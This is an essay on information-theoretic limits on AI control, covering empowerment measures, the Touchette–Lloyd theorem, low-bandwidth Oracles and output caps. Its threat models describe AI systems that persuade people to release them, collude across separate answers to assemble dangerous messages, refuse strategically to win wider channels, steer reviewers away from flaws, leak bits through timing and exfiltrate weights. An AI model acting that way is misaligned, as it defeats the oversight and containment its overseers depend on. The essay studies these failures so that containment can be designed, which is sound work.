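None of these quantities can stand in for the one below it. The board of seven switches gives a person 9 bits of empowerment but no way to attain any of their four goals. A different interface lets them attain any of the four, yet gives only 3.7 bits of empowerment and 2 bits of goal revelation, so a machine that maximized empowerment would give them the board. Revelation doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Suppose a person has two possible goals and attains the one they pursue 90% of the time, which gives 0.9 bits of revelation and a lower limit of 0.53 bits. If somebody swaps the controls, so that pursuing one goal brings about the other, revelation stays the same, but the person never gets what they wanted and the lower limit drops to zero. The measures also disagree in situations that weren't designed to separate them. In 1,000 random sets of 50 situations, the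 situation with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in only 57.8% of the sets.

All four quantities are 1 bit for the person with the button, just as they are for the hall lamp. Listing two million goals doesn't change revelation, because a blackout shows only that the person wanted darkness somewhere. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a second lower bound that allows overlapping goals like these, and it is also 1 bit. They acknowledge that every figure depends on which goals are listed and how likely each one is, but no list would help here, because revelation cannot exceed empowerment, which is 1 bit for the button.

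A measure has to record how much things matter to rank the button reliably. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between the state an agent brings about and the state that would have followed if it had been passive. A distance that counts dark houses would rank the button above the lamp. But the researchers warned that the result may depend heavily on how the designer describes states and measures distance. A spinning fan, for example, could count as either constant or constantly changing. It also isn't always clear what being passive means, since an agent carrying a heavy box does harm if it suddenly stops.

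Other measures use values directly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a measure of harm, proposed by Richens and colleagues, that compares how well off a person is when an AI system acts and when it does not. Oberman's index of disempowerment similarly subtracts the value a person can expect with the adviser from the value they could have attained alone, with both judged by the utility function they started with. Either measure counts a million dark houses as worse than one dark hall, provided that the utilities reflect how badly a night without heating affects the people inside. But someone who could assign those utilities to each of the adviser's 1,024 messages would already know which messages were disastrous, and could remove them without counting any bits.

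## What the agent knows: can limiting observation limit control?

An adviser that has seen the combination of a safe can open it every time, while one that has to guess succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Both send 10 bits, so the difference comes entirely from what they know. A designer could therefore limit what the agent learns about the world instead of limiting its output. Like an output cap, this limit would apply whatever the agent wanted. It would also suit agents that have to write a lot but need to know little, such as a translator that needs only the text.

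### Entropy reduction and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem

One of the few theorems on this question comes from control theory. It measures control by how much entropy a system loses, because holding a system in a definite state removes uncertainty about it. Reducing entropy is necessary for this kind of control but not sufficient.

Some systems lose entropy without anyone looking at them. A handbrake brings a car to rest whatever its speed was, whereas a driver has to see the road to keep the car in its lane. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much better the second kind of control can be. Let $S$ be the state before the agent acts, $M$ its output and $W$ the state afterwards. Then

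$$H(S)-H(W)\le B+I(S;M)$$

where $B$ is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit that the output carries about the state allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction.

A short proof uses an observation from Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), which is that an informed agent amounts to a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions when the agent sends a particular message $m$. On those occasions it acts just like a blind agent that always sends $m$, except that the states it meets have the distribution $P(s|m)$ instead of $P(s)$. Since $B$ covers every starting distribution, the entropy falls by at most $B$ on those occasions. Averaging over the messages gives $H(S|M)-H(W|M)\le B$. Finally, $H(S)$ equals $H(S|M)+I(S;M)$, and $H(W)$ is at least $H(W|M)$, so

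$$H(S)-H(W)\le H(S|M)+I(S;M)-H(W|M)\le B+I(S;M)$$

The theorem is false without the words "from any starting distribution". Suppose a machine has 1,024 states, numbered from 0. If the agent names the current state, the machine goes to state 0, and otherwise it jumps at random to one of the other 1,023. The machine starts in one of two states, with equal chances. An agent that sees the starting state has 1 bit of information and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind agent guesses wrong half the time, so the entropy rises to about 6 bits, a reduction of −5. If the blind agent's result from the same start were the baseline, one observed bit could improve it only to −4, but the informed agent achieved 1. The theorem holds because $B$ is 0. A blind agent can achieve a reduction of 0 if the machine always starts in the same state, and no blind agent can do better from any start.

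The baseline can also be enormous. If each of a million houses has its lights on or off according to its own coin toss, the pattern of lights has a million bits of entropy. A blind agent with one bit of output can remove all million bits by pressing a button that cuts the power to every house. A cap on observation wouldn't prevent this. The theorem also doesn't restrict agents that raise entropy. For example, someone can shuffle a hospital's patient records without reading any of them.

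### One observed bit

Touchette and Lloyd illustrated their theorem with a two-state system that the controller can either leave alone or reverse. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end works like this if it is on whenever the two switches differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Somebody sets the upstairs switch by tossing a fair coin, and the agent sets the downstairs switch.

An agent that can't see the upstairs switch has no control over the lamp, just as a switch had no average effect across houses with opposite wiring. If the agent can see the switch, it can keep the lamp on or keep it off, so observing one bit gives it one bit of control. This is exactly what the theorem allows, because reversing a state never merges two states into one, and $B$ is therefore 0. An agent that misreads the upstairs switch one time in 100 also reaches the theorem's limit. Its own setting carries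 0.919 bits about that switch, and the lamp's entropy falls by the same amount.

Wentworth's theorem that bits of optimization never increase with distance from the agent also fails for the lamp if the agent's output is measured while ignoring its observation. An agent that wants darkness sets its switch to match the upstairs switch. Its switch is then up half the time, as it would be under the default of random output, so the output's KL divergence from the default is zero. But the lamp, which is on half the time by default, is now always off, a divergence of 1 bit.

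Wentworth's proof needs the world to respond to a given output in the same way whether the agent or the default produced it. Here it doesn't, because when the agent's switch is up, the other switch is always up too. We can repair the theorem by judging the output together with the state that the agent observed. If the default is a blind policy, then

$$D(W)\le D(M,S)=D(M)+I(S;M)$$

For the lamp, this allows 0 bits from the output and 1 bit from what the output reveals about the upstairs switch. When the default output is $k$ random bits, the right-hand side equals $k-H(M|S)$, which is at most $k$. Observation can therefore hide some of the divergence from anyone who looks only at the output, but the outcome is still at most $k$ bits from the default.

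### Sensitivity and steering

In a chaotic system, small causes have large effects, so a small output might seem to have great power. The doubling map, about the simplest such system, takes a point between 0 and 1, doubles it, discards any whole number, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the point moves to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Each step deletes the first digit after the binary point and moves the others one place to the left. The first digit determines whether the point is in the left or right half, so after 19 steps the original 20th digit determines it.

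On a track one metre long, flipping the 20th digit moves the point by about a thousandth of a millimetre. Nineteen steps later, the point is in the opposite half of the track from where it would have been. An agent can use this sensitivity to choose the half only if it knows the digit. If it doesn't, and 0 and 1 are equally likely, flipping the digit leaves them equally likely, as with the lamp.

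Knowing the first 19 digits would not help, because they are gone by then. The agent needs only one bit, but to read it, an ordinary instrument would have to measure the position to about a thousandth of a millimetre, and would record the other 19 digits too. A designer who counts everything the instrument records would get 20 bits, but the mutual information in the theorem would be 1 bit, because it includes only what the output carries about the state.

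An agent that could overwrite the digit with a 0, instead of flipping it, would not need to know the digit. Touchette and Lloyd likewise distinguish actions that merge states, which can remove entropy without any information about the state, from actions that only rearrange states, which need that information to do so.

A controller needs a continuing supply of information to keep a chaotic system under control. Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, $x \to rx(1-x)$, with a controller that makes small changes to $r$. If nearby points separate by a factor of at least $2^{\lambda}$ per step on average under every available setting, the controller has to gather at least $\lambda$ bits per step to stop its uncertainty from growing. For the doubling map, $\lambda$ is 1, so the controller needs at least one bit per step. If the agent knows only that the point is somewhere in a one-centimetre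 stretch of the track, doubling spreads the possible positions over two centimetres. To keep them within one, the agent has to find out which half of the stretch the point is in and shift the point accordingly before the next doubling.

An observation cap works well against this kind of control. With a cap of 10 bits, the agent could hold the point for ten steps, but seven steps later it would have no information about where the point was on the track.

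### The password

With the lamp and the doubling map, each observed bit was worth one bit of control. Wentworth conjectured that this was the most it could ever be worth, so that observing $n$ bits would add at most $n$ bits of optimization. He measured optimization as a capacity. The agent receives a random goal and chooses its output using both the goal and the observation. The question is how much the outcome can reveal about the goal, over all ways of choosing. In symbols, the conjecture was

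$$C_{\text{informed}}-C_{\text{blind}}\le n$$

A counterexample soon followed, in which a machine accepts a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message; otherwise, the outcome is blank. An agent that hasn't seen the password guesses right about once in a million billion attempts, so its capacity is $2^{-50}\times 1{,}000{,}000$, or about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password has a capacity of about a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about 20,000 bits of capacity per bit observed, and this figure can grow without limit if the machine accepts longer messages.

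The Touchette–Lloyd theorem still holds because it concerns entropy reduction rather than capacity. Without the password, the outcome is almost always blank, so there is hardly any entropy to remove. The password lets the agent choose among $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ outcomes, but entropy reduction doesn't measure how much choice the agent has.

The theorem still holds if the machine's memory starts out full of random digits, which the right password lets the agent overwrite. An informed agent can then remove a million bits of entropy, while a blind one can remove only about a billionth of a bit. But the baseline $B$ also covers starting distributions in which the password is always the same, and a blind agent that always sent that password would wipe the memory too. $B$ is therefore a million bits, and the theorem's limit for the informed agent is 1,000,050 bits. That limit is correct, but it is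 little help to someone who chose the password at random to keep it secret.

Capping an agent's output still limits its control, however much it observes. The agent in the counterexample sends 1,000,050 bits, whereas an adviser with 10 bits of output has a capacity of at most 10 bits whatever it has observed. The ratio bound of 1,024 also holds for informed policies. If a designer connected the adviser to this machine and gave it a printed list of 1,024 pairs of passwords and messages to choose from, the probability that the list included the right password would be at most one in a trillion. If the password wasn't listed, the adviser couldn't send it even after seeing it.

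Observation caps do have a ratio bound of their own. A blind agent can always guess what it would have observed and act on the guess. If there are at most $2^n$ possible readings and it guesses uniformly at random, it is right with a probability of at least $2^{-n}$ whatever the true reading is. For every event $E$, therefore,

$$P_{\text{informed}}(E)\le 2^n \max_m P(E|m)$$

Here $P(E|m)$ is the probability of the event if the agent always sends $m$. (The argument works for probabilities because a wrong guess can't make them negative. It fails for capacity, since a blind agent's wrong guesses about the staircase switch exactly cancel its right ones.)

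This bound compares the agent with the best blind policy, whereas the bound for output caps compares it with random output. So the designer must first show that no fixed message, such as "open the floodgates", is dangerous, and with a million bits of output there are far too many messages to check.

The bound also needs a limit on the number of possible readings, because a limit on average information fails for the same reason as an entropy cap on output. If an agent sees the 50-bit password and sends it on one day in 100, and sends nothing on the other days, its output carries half a bit about the password on average, but the agent still gets in on one day in 100.

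### Reversible worlds and knowledge of laws

One reader objected that the password machine was artificial, because if a few observed bits commonly allowed enormous effects, the right word or gesture would work like magic. Another reader replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process is a small piece of knowledge, yet it lets chemists make ammonia in bulk for fertilizer and explosives. The first reader answered that this is knowledge of the laws of nature, not of the world's current state.

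One reply to Wentworth's question developed this distinction in a model. The whole world is a string of $N$ bits, and its laws are a sequence of reversible operations, because microscopic physics does not destroy information. The password machine as described is not reversible, since copying a message into memory erases what was there before. A reversible lock has to swap bits instead. The simplest one compares two bits and, if they are equal, swaps another two.

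Building this lock takes three Fredkin gates, each of which swaps two bits whenever a third bit is 1. It also takes two extra bits, which the reply calls fuel, that start in known states and end up scrambled. To use the lock, an agent has to know which bits the gates act on. In a world of about a billion bits, specifying one position takes 30 bits, so the agent needs 270 bits of knowledge about the gates' nine positions to control one bit. If the world's basic operation is a more complicated gate that acts on four bits, the lock needs no fuel and only 120 bits of knowledge. But listing a million such operations would still take 120 million bits, so an agent that had to know its world's laws as a complete list would always know more bits than it could control.

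Real laws are regular, though, so an agent can know them in compressed form. The rule "if these two bits are equal, swap this block of a million bits with that one" can be specified by four positions and a length, which take 140 bits in all. The respondent had set out to disprove the password example, but concluded that even a reversible world puts no limit on how much optimization one observed bit can enable. In practice, the world must already contain the lock, and the agent must have fuel and know the relevant laws.

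An agent that doesn't know some of the laws gradually loses control. If it doesn't know a fraction $u$ of the operations, each unknown one may scramble a bit that its plan depends on. In a world of $N$ bits, the number of usable bits then falls as $e^{-ut/N}$ after $t$ operations. With a million bits and half the operations unknown, half of the usable bits are gone after about 1.4 million operations.

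Accounting for the agent's need for energy and for knowledge of the environment's laws does not make a cap on observation an effective limit on control. At room temperature, erasing a million bits takes a minimum of about $3\times10^{-15}$ joules, and a burning match releases far more than that. The information needed about the laws can also be small. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, in which every possible set of transition rules is equally likely. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward carries exactly $n\log m$ bits about those rules. With 1,024 states and 1,024 actions, that is 10,240 bits, the same amount needed to specify the policy itself.

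But if all sets of rules are equally likely, the environment has no regularities, and what an agent learns in one state is no use in another. In a world with regular laws, a short description can replace most of those 10,240 bits. People have also applied many of these laws in systems that an agent can use without understanding them. A thief with the password to a bank account, for example, doesn't need to know how the bank's software works. An agent can also know laws in advance, and a cap on its future observations would not count that knowledge.

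### Distance from a goal

To enforce an observation cap, a designer might want to infer from an agent's results how much it knows. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a lower bound. If $B$ is the largest entropy reduction a blind agent can achieve, an agent that reduces entropy by more than $B$ must have mutual information with the system's state at least equal to the excess. This bound can be far below the true value. Suppose a machine has 1,024 equally likely states, and it goes to state 0 if the agent names its current state and otherwise stays as it is. An agent sees the first nine binary digits of the state and always guesses that the last is 1. The entropy falls from 10 bits to 5.49. A blind agent can reduce entropy by 1 bit from a suitable starting distribution, so the theorem implies only that the agent has at least 3.51 bits of information, when it actually has 9.

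Entropy also does not depend on which outcome the agent brings about. Dovetail, a group that does mathematical research on agents, has listed as possible projects extending the theorem to several time steps and replacing entropy with utility. Simply substituting utility does not work, because the baseline would allow a blind agent to start in whichever state offers the greatest improvement and send the best message for it. No informed agent could do better, so the theorem would never show that an agent knew anything.

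A theorem from August 2026 avoids this problem by keeping the starting distribution fixed. The goal is a distribution $G(w|s)$, which specifies how likely each outcome should be in each initial state. A policy's loss is its average KL divergence from the goal:

$$L(\pi)=\sum_s P(s)\,D\big(G(\cdot|s)\,\|\,P_\pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Let $L_{\text{blind}}$ be the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve from the same starting distribution. The theorem then has the form

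$$L_{\text{blind}}-L(\pi)\le I(S;M)+c\sqrt{L(\pi)}$$

where $c$ depends on the probabilities of the initial states. A more general version gives the baseline agent some information and counts only what the other agent knows beyond that.

The proof compares the agent with a blind copy, which sends each message as often overall as the agent does but ignores the state. If the agent achieves its goal perfectly, the copy's loss is the divergence between the two agents' outcomes. By the data processing inequality, this is at most the divergence between their messages, which averages $I(S;M)$ over states. The best blind policy does at least as well as the copy, so the theorem follows with no correction term.

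The correction is necessary for imperfect agents. Suppose an adviser sends the correct combination for a safe half the time, and otherwise sends one of the other 1,023 at random. Its loss is 1 bit, which is 9 bits less than the best blind policy's loss of 10 bits, but its messages carry only 4 bits of information about the combination.

The new theorem does better than Touchette–Lloyd when a blind agent can fail reliably. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is to go out suitably equipped every day, so staying at home always fails. A blind agent does best by tossing a coin for the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella would give infinite loss, because it never achieves the goal on dry days. An agent that gets it right 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.0145 bits.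 The argument behind the theorem implies that this agent's choices carry at least roughly three-quarters of a bit of information about the weather. The true minimum is 0.919 bits.

The Touchette–Lloyd bound is uninformative here. If the outcome records only whether the agent went out suitably equipped, the informed agent reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.081 bits. A blind agent that always stays at home never goes out suitably equipped, so it reduces the entropy by the full 1 bit. The lower bound on the informed agent's knowledge is therefore negative.

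In a second example, a service has six equally likely faults and an operator has five possible repairs. One repair fixes two of the faults, and each of the others fixes one. A blind operator can reduce its loss to 2.25 bits at best, by choosing the two-fault repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. An operator that always fixes the fault has zero loss, so it must have at least 2.25 bits of information about which fault occurred. Touchette–Lloyd guarantees only 0.26 bits, because its baseline includes a blind operator that always tries a repair for one fault when the service has one of the other five. That operator removes 2.32 bits of entropy by leaving the service broken every time.

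The baseline is also easier to compute. An algorithm much like Blahut–Arimoto finds the best blind operator in one round by shifting probability towards the actions that help most where the current policy does badly. Touchette–Lloyd instead requires a search over all starting distributions.

Applied to an observation cap, the theorem implies that an agent can achieve a goal perfectly in every state only if its output carries at least $L_{\text{blind}}$ bits about the state. Opening the safe every time takes 10 bits of knowledge about the combination. Blacking out a million houses takes none, because pressing the button works in every state. $L_{\text{blind}}$ is therefore zero for that goal, and an agent that observed nothing could achieve it.

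## Short answers, repeated questions and long messages

Limits on an agent's output hold up better than limits on what it observes, and some AI researchers have designed systems around them. They use the term Oracle for an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a low-bandwidth Oracle, which has to pick each answer from a list that its designers have approved. The adviser with 1,024 messages becomes a system of this kind once somebody has read the list and removed anything dangerous. The argument's second premise, which limits the output over the whole period of interest, is harder to satisfy with this design because an Oracle's owner will want to ask it more than one question.

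Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible output would lead people to release it from confinement, and release would earn it more reward than any honest answer. An Oracle that could say anything would produce that output, but a low-bandwidth Oracle can't because the output is not on its list of allowed outputs.

Whether a list of answers is safe depends on what the answers are, not on how many there are. A list of a million harmless answers is safe even though choosing one can convey about 20 bits, while a list of two answers conveys at most 1 bit but is unsafe if one of them is dangerous. If no answer on the list can cause a disaster, every policy that chooses from it has zero probability of causing one, and the ratio bound adds nothing.

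Length still matters because somebody has to check the answers. Suppose each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous without the checkers noticing. A list of 1,024 answers then has up to about a 0.1% chance of containing such an answer, and an agent that wants it will find it. A list of a million answers would contain about one on average. The ratio bound's factor of $2^k$ applies here to the checkers' errors instead of to random messages.

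When the list of possible messages is too long to read, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. This limit replaces checking the messages, so it is only as reliable as the estimate. They think yes-or-no answers are very unlikely to lead to the system's release. Whether such an answer could cause another kind of disaster depends on the question. A one-bit "yes" could do so if an engineer has asked whether to open the floodgates.

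### Rewards that end with each question

For $T$ answers of $k$ bits each, the bit count in the second premise must be $kT$. The adviser's 30 daily messages come to 300 bits, which raises the ratio bound's factor from 1,024 to about $2\times10^{90}$.

Armstrong and O'Rourke handle this through the reward instead of the count. They want the system to care only about the reward for its current answer, and they end the episode before anyone asks the next question. Suppose the list $L$ contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. When the week is over, the designers rank the companies and give an answer that came in place $r$ a reward of

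$$R = \frac{|L|-r}{|L|-1}$$

The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. A system that also cared about next month's rewards might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

The design now depends on the agent's goals, because an episodic reward works only if the agent cares about just one episode. Designers choose the reward, but they don't directly choose what a trained system ends up pursuing. This problem came up in the comments on *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle. One reader worried that a system might cooperate with itself across related questions, and proposed subtracting the average loss on the other questions from the loss on each one, so that cooperation would bring no net gain. But the subtracted term doesn't depend on the answer to the current question, so gradient descent, which trains a system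 by small changes that lower its loss, would make exactly the same changes as before. The reader admitted that this kind of training doesn't distinguish a system that cares about one episode from one that cares about all of them.

There is a milder way for risk to accumulate, and it needs no assumption about goals. Suppose that, whatever has already happened, a random next answer would set off a disaster with probability at most $p$. The agent's actual next answer then does so with probability at most $2^k p$, and adding this up over $T$ answers gives

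$$P(\text{disaster}) \le T\,2^k p$$

If $p$ is one in a billion, 30 answers of 10 bits carry a risk of at most about one in 33,000. This bound is useful, unlike one with a factor of $2^{300}$. But the condition has to hold after every possible sequence of earlier answers, and it fails when answers can be joined.

### Safe halves of a dangerous answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. The designers might ask Oracle A for the first five bits and Oracle B for the last five. Each Oracle has 32 permitted answers, so the designers have checked at most 64. These answers combine into $32\times32 = 1{,}024$ pairs, which nobody has checked. Even if every individual answer is safe, some pair may not be. If one pair forms a dangerous message that would benefit both systems, A can supply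 one half and B the other.

Two random answers would form that pair with probability 1/1,024, but after A's half has arrived, a random answer from B completes the message with probability 1/32. The smallest possible $p$ is therefore 1/32, and multiplying it by B's 32 answers gives a bound of 1.

The remedy is to finish with A before asking B anything. If the designers can check A's half of the answer without B's, they can reward A, shut it down, and then turn to B. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for a low-bandwidth Oracle break into small parts that people can verify one by one. Checking in this order gives A no reason to contribute to a dangerous pair, provided that A's goals are limited to the episode, as its reward is. A and B could still produce such a pair, so a designer who isn't sure about A's goals has to read all 1,024 possible pairs.

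Waiting for each reward also makes the system slow. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose asking the Oracle which of many research projects deserves funding, then funding its choice along with another project picked at random. The reward would depend on how much better the Oracle's choice turns out. If it takes a year to judge the results, the Oracle can answer one such question a year. With 1,024 projects on the list, that is 10 bits a year, though those bits may be very useful if they identify the best project.

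### Answers that make themselves true

People read a low-bandwidth Oracle's answer before the event it predicts, so the answer can change the event. Suppose the Oracle is asked which company's shares will rise most in a week, and that if it said nothing, company A's would rise by 5%, B's by 4% and C's by 1%. If investors push up whichever company it names by half a percentage point, A is still the only correct answer. If they push it up by ten points, every answer is correct and earns the full reward. The reward then gives the Oracle no reason to prefer A, so any other aim it has can determine which company it names. On a list of 1,024 companies, it would have 10 bits of control over which one prospers.

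Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer would be the same had the system left its answer blank. They recommend these questions and questions whose answer does not affect the outcome. To recognize such questions, a designer has to predict how people would react to each answer on the list.

They also built a small example with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company $i$ makes a profit of $26-i$. If people do read it, the company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a prediction of 6. A system designed to make its published predictions accurate would predict 10.5, because $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$. The forecast would be perfect, and publishing it would raise the profit by 75%.

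In a different approach to this example, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network as a counterfactual Oracle, which earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer. Its error in predicting the undisturbed profits fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong because people reacted to them. This design doesn't limit the length of the answers, so its safety depends on the reward alone.

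Advice can also change who ought to receive it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI system with two users, one of whom appears to be defending against the other. If the system's advice tells the apparent defender enough to sabotage the attacker first, they swap roles, and it is no longer clear which user the system should favour.

### Proving that an answer is almost random

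Nobody can write out a list of all acceptable answers when the answers are long, as mathematical proofs and computer programs are. One entry in the 2019 contest would let the system send a long answer but limit how much of it the system chooses. The designers first fix a probability distribution $Q$ over the acceptable answers, for example one that favours short strings. The system then has to prove, to a simple checking program that the designers trust, that its own distribution $P$ satisfies

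$$P(a)\le c\,Q(a)\quad\text{for every answer } a$$

People draw an answer from $P$ only after that. When $c=1$, the two distributions must be identical, so the system decides only whether people get an answer at all, which is one bit. Each doubling of $c$ adds one bit. Suppose a theorem has $2^{30}$ acceptable proofs, all equally likely under $Q$, and $c$ is 8. The system can narrow the proofs down to $2^{27}$ of its choosing, but the draw among those is random, so it has selected 3 of the 30 bits. An ordinary list of 1,024 messages is the special case in which $Q$ is uniform and $c$ is 1,024.

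This is the same kind of cap as a quantilizer's, but people need to trust only the checker and whatever draws the answer, not the system itself.

The guarantee is only as good as $Q$. The entry raises a concern about cases where careful people would arrive at a safe answer but a random draw would not. For instance, a random program that predicts some data well may also do other things. Proofs might have the same problem, since logicians can translate proofs into programs and back.

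The author also warned against raising $c$ until the system answers. A system that cares about later attempts could get ten more bits by refusing at $c=1$, refusing nine more times as the designers keep doubling $c$, and then answering at $c=1{,}024$.

### A single bit, and whether it is any use

It is hard to remove all choice from a long answer, even when the answer must be a formally valid proof. In the comments on *Contest*, someone suggested that such a proof would contain no hidden messages. Another reader replied that it easily could, because whoever writes a proof can add unnecessary steps. Other commenters proposed limiting the system's freedom by accepting only the shortest proof, or by ranking the options and requiring the lowest. If the rules leave exactly one acceptable proof, the system can choose only whether to supply it.

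A provability oracle reports only whether a system has produced a valid proof of a mathematical statement. People give the system the statement, and it looks for a proof from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A simple checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, then deletes the proof. If the checker has no flaws, a 1 guarantees that the statement is provable, even if the system is untrustworthy. A 0 doesn't show that the statement is unprovable, since the system may have found a proof and withheld it.

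Yudkowsky accepted that something like this might be safe, but objected that it might also be too limited to matter. Other people will keep building less restricted AI systems, so a safe system has to help with the danger from those, and nobody had described a plan for doing that just by knowing which theorems are provable. Such an oracle could advance parts of mathematics by decades, but in his and his colleagues' research at MIRI, the hard part was usually working out which theorem they wanted to prove. If the system could also propose theorems, it would have a wide output channel again.

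This objection is fair for the provability oracle, but less so for short answers in general. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* describes a scheme for criticizing plans, which was one of two joint winners for the low-bandwidth design. People list lines of thought about what could go wrong with a plan for building safe AI, and the system picks one. They spend time on that line and on another chosen at random, and reward the system if its choice was more useful. A ten-bit answer could save months of work. But no checker can verify the choice the way it can verify a proof, and a hostile system could direct people away from the fatal flaw.

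Yes-or-no answers can also add up to a long message. Someone could ask whether a program that has some desirable property and starts with the digit 0 provably exists, then ask about the next digit, and so on. About a million answers would give them a million-digit program. The system could not have given a false yes at any stage, but by withholding proofs it could have steered them towards whichever suitable program it preferred.

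### Long replies and many copies

Language models in general use can send far more information than this adviser. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabulary sizes vary, but if there are $2^{17}=131{,}072$ tokens, each carries at most 17 bits. A reply of 500 tokens then carries at most 8,500 bits, which the adviser would need 850 days to send.

Nearly all of the $2^{8500}$ possible strings are gibberish, so real replies have far less than 8500 bits of entropy, but the ratio bound has to count every string.

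Many copies of a model can run at once. Identical copies that receive the same input, with no randomness, all send the same reply, so together they have no more possible outputs than one copy. Copies that work on different tasks can send different replies, so their bits add up. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. If each agent sent one 500-token reply, their combined limit would be 255 million bits.

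Over that month the agents made more than a billion decisions. If each decision were a yes or no, the total would be a billion bits, and if each were 500 tokens long, it would be 8.5 trillion bits. No one could read all the possible outputs of such a system in advance, the way Armstrong and O'Rourke's designers read their list. Anthropic relies instead on inspecting what the agents do. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

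### Harms that need many bits

A bit limit is more useful against harms that require a large transfer of data. The clearest case is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model elsewhere. If the weights take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, sending them at a million bits a second takes about 93 days. The same connection can carry more than 100 replies of 500 tokens every second, so a system can still be useful under this limit.

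Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had begun to limit how fast data could leave the secure computing environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, a low limit would make them slow to copy. The company called these controls preliminary and somewhat experimental, but expected over time to reach rates so low that a thief would have great difficulty copying the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's other systems. To set the limits, its staff also had to find out what data was leaving and why, which helped them detect intrusions.

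Theft is still possible under the limit, but it takes 93 days, which gives the defenders time to respond. If they need a week to notice unusual traffic and block it, any limit below about 13 million bits a second stops a thief from copying a full terabyte first. Anthropic could make this calculation without knowing who the thief was or what the thief wanted, so the method keeps some of the independence from goals that made output caps attractive. It does require an estimate of how long detection takes.

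Some dangerous knowledge also takes a lot of text to convey. Anthropic consulted specialists on chemical, biological and similar weapons, who thought that AI models would add to the risk mostly by helping people through long processes over many interactions. The company therefore concentrates its misuse safeguards on extended assistance and does not intend them to block single facts that are already easy to find. These safeguards assess the content of conversations rather than count bits, but they rest on a similar judgement about how much information a person would need to extract.

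Other secrets are short. A 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at a million bits a second. To make the transfer take a week, the defenders would have to slow the connection to one bit every 39 minutes.

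## What a proof of the limit covers

The argument's first premise is that the agent affects the world only through its counted output. There is evidence that this premise fails in practice: in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents in supposedly isolated security tests had reached other organizations' systems. A designer would therefore like a proof that nothing gets out except the adviser's 10 bits. Computer scientists can prove this kind of statement about a mathematical model of a program and its machine, but a real program can affect people in ways the model omits.

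### Counting a program's outputs

The strictest limit is zero bits. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for this case. SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second later sees. Noninterference fails if an outsider could ever see a difference between two runs of the system that differ only in their secrets. There are usually far too many pairs of runs to test, so people prove the property by reasoning about the code.

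An adviser that satisfied noninterference would be useless, because its reader would see the same thing whatever it advised. To prove a limit of $k$ bits instead, researchers use quantitative information flow, which in its simplest form counts the different outputs that a program can produce. Here is a program of five lines that stands between an adviser and its reader:

```
x = adviser()      # any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295
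y = x mod 1024
if y is odd:
    y = y - 1
print(y)
```

The adviser's reply $x$ has 32 bits. The second line keeps only the remainder after division by 1,024, which leaves 1,024 possibilities. The next two lines round odd numbers down, so the program can print only even numbers from 0 to 1,022. It can print every one of these, because the adviser could return that number. The program therefore has 512 reachable outputs, so the limit is 9 bits.

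Two runs that print different numbers can refute a claim of noninterference, but refuting the 9-bit limit would take 513 runs that all print different numbers. For a program without randomness, the logarithm of the number of reachable outputs is also the worst-case count used earlier for leaked secrets. Counting the outputs exactly is hard for long programs, but a safety limit needs only an upper bound. For example, showing that $y$ is always below 1,024 proves a limit of 10 bits.

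The count holds however `adviser()` chooses its number, as long as `adviser()` does nothing except return that number. If it can also write a file or open a network connection while running, counting the printed numbers misses those effects.

### Timing, silence and the bill

The program takes slightly longer when $y$ is odd, because it has to do a subtraction. Someone with a precise enough clock could use the delay to tell whether $y$ was odd, and so recover the tenth bit that the subtraction was supposed to remove. The proof that there are 512 outputs is still correct, but it models only the printed numbers and not when they are printed.

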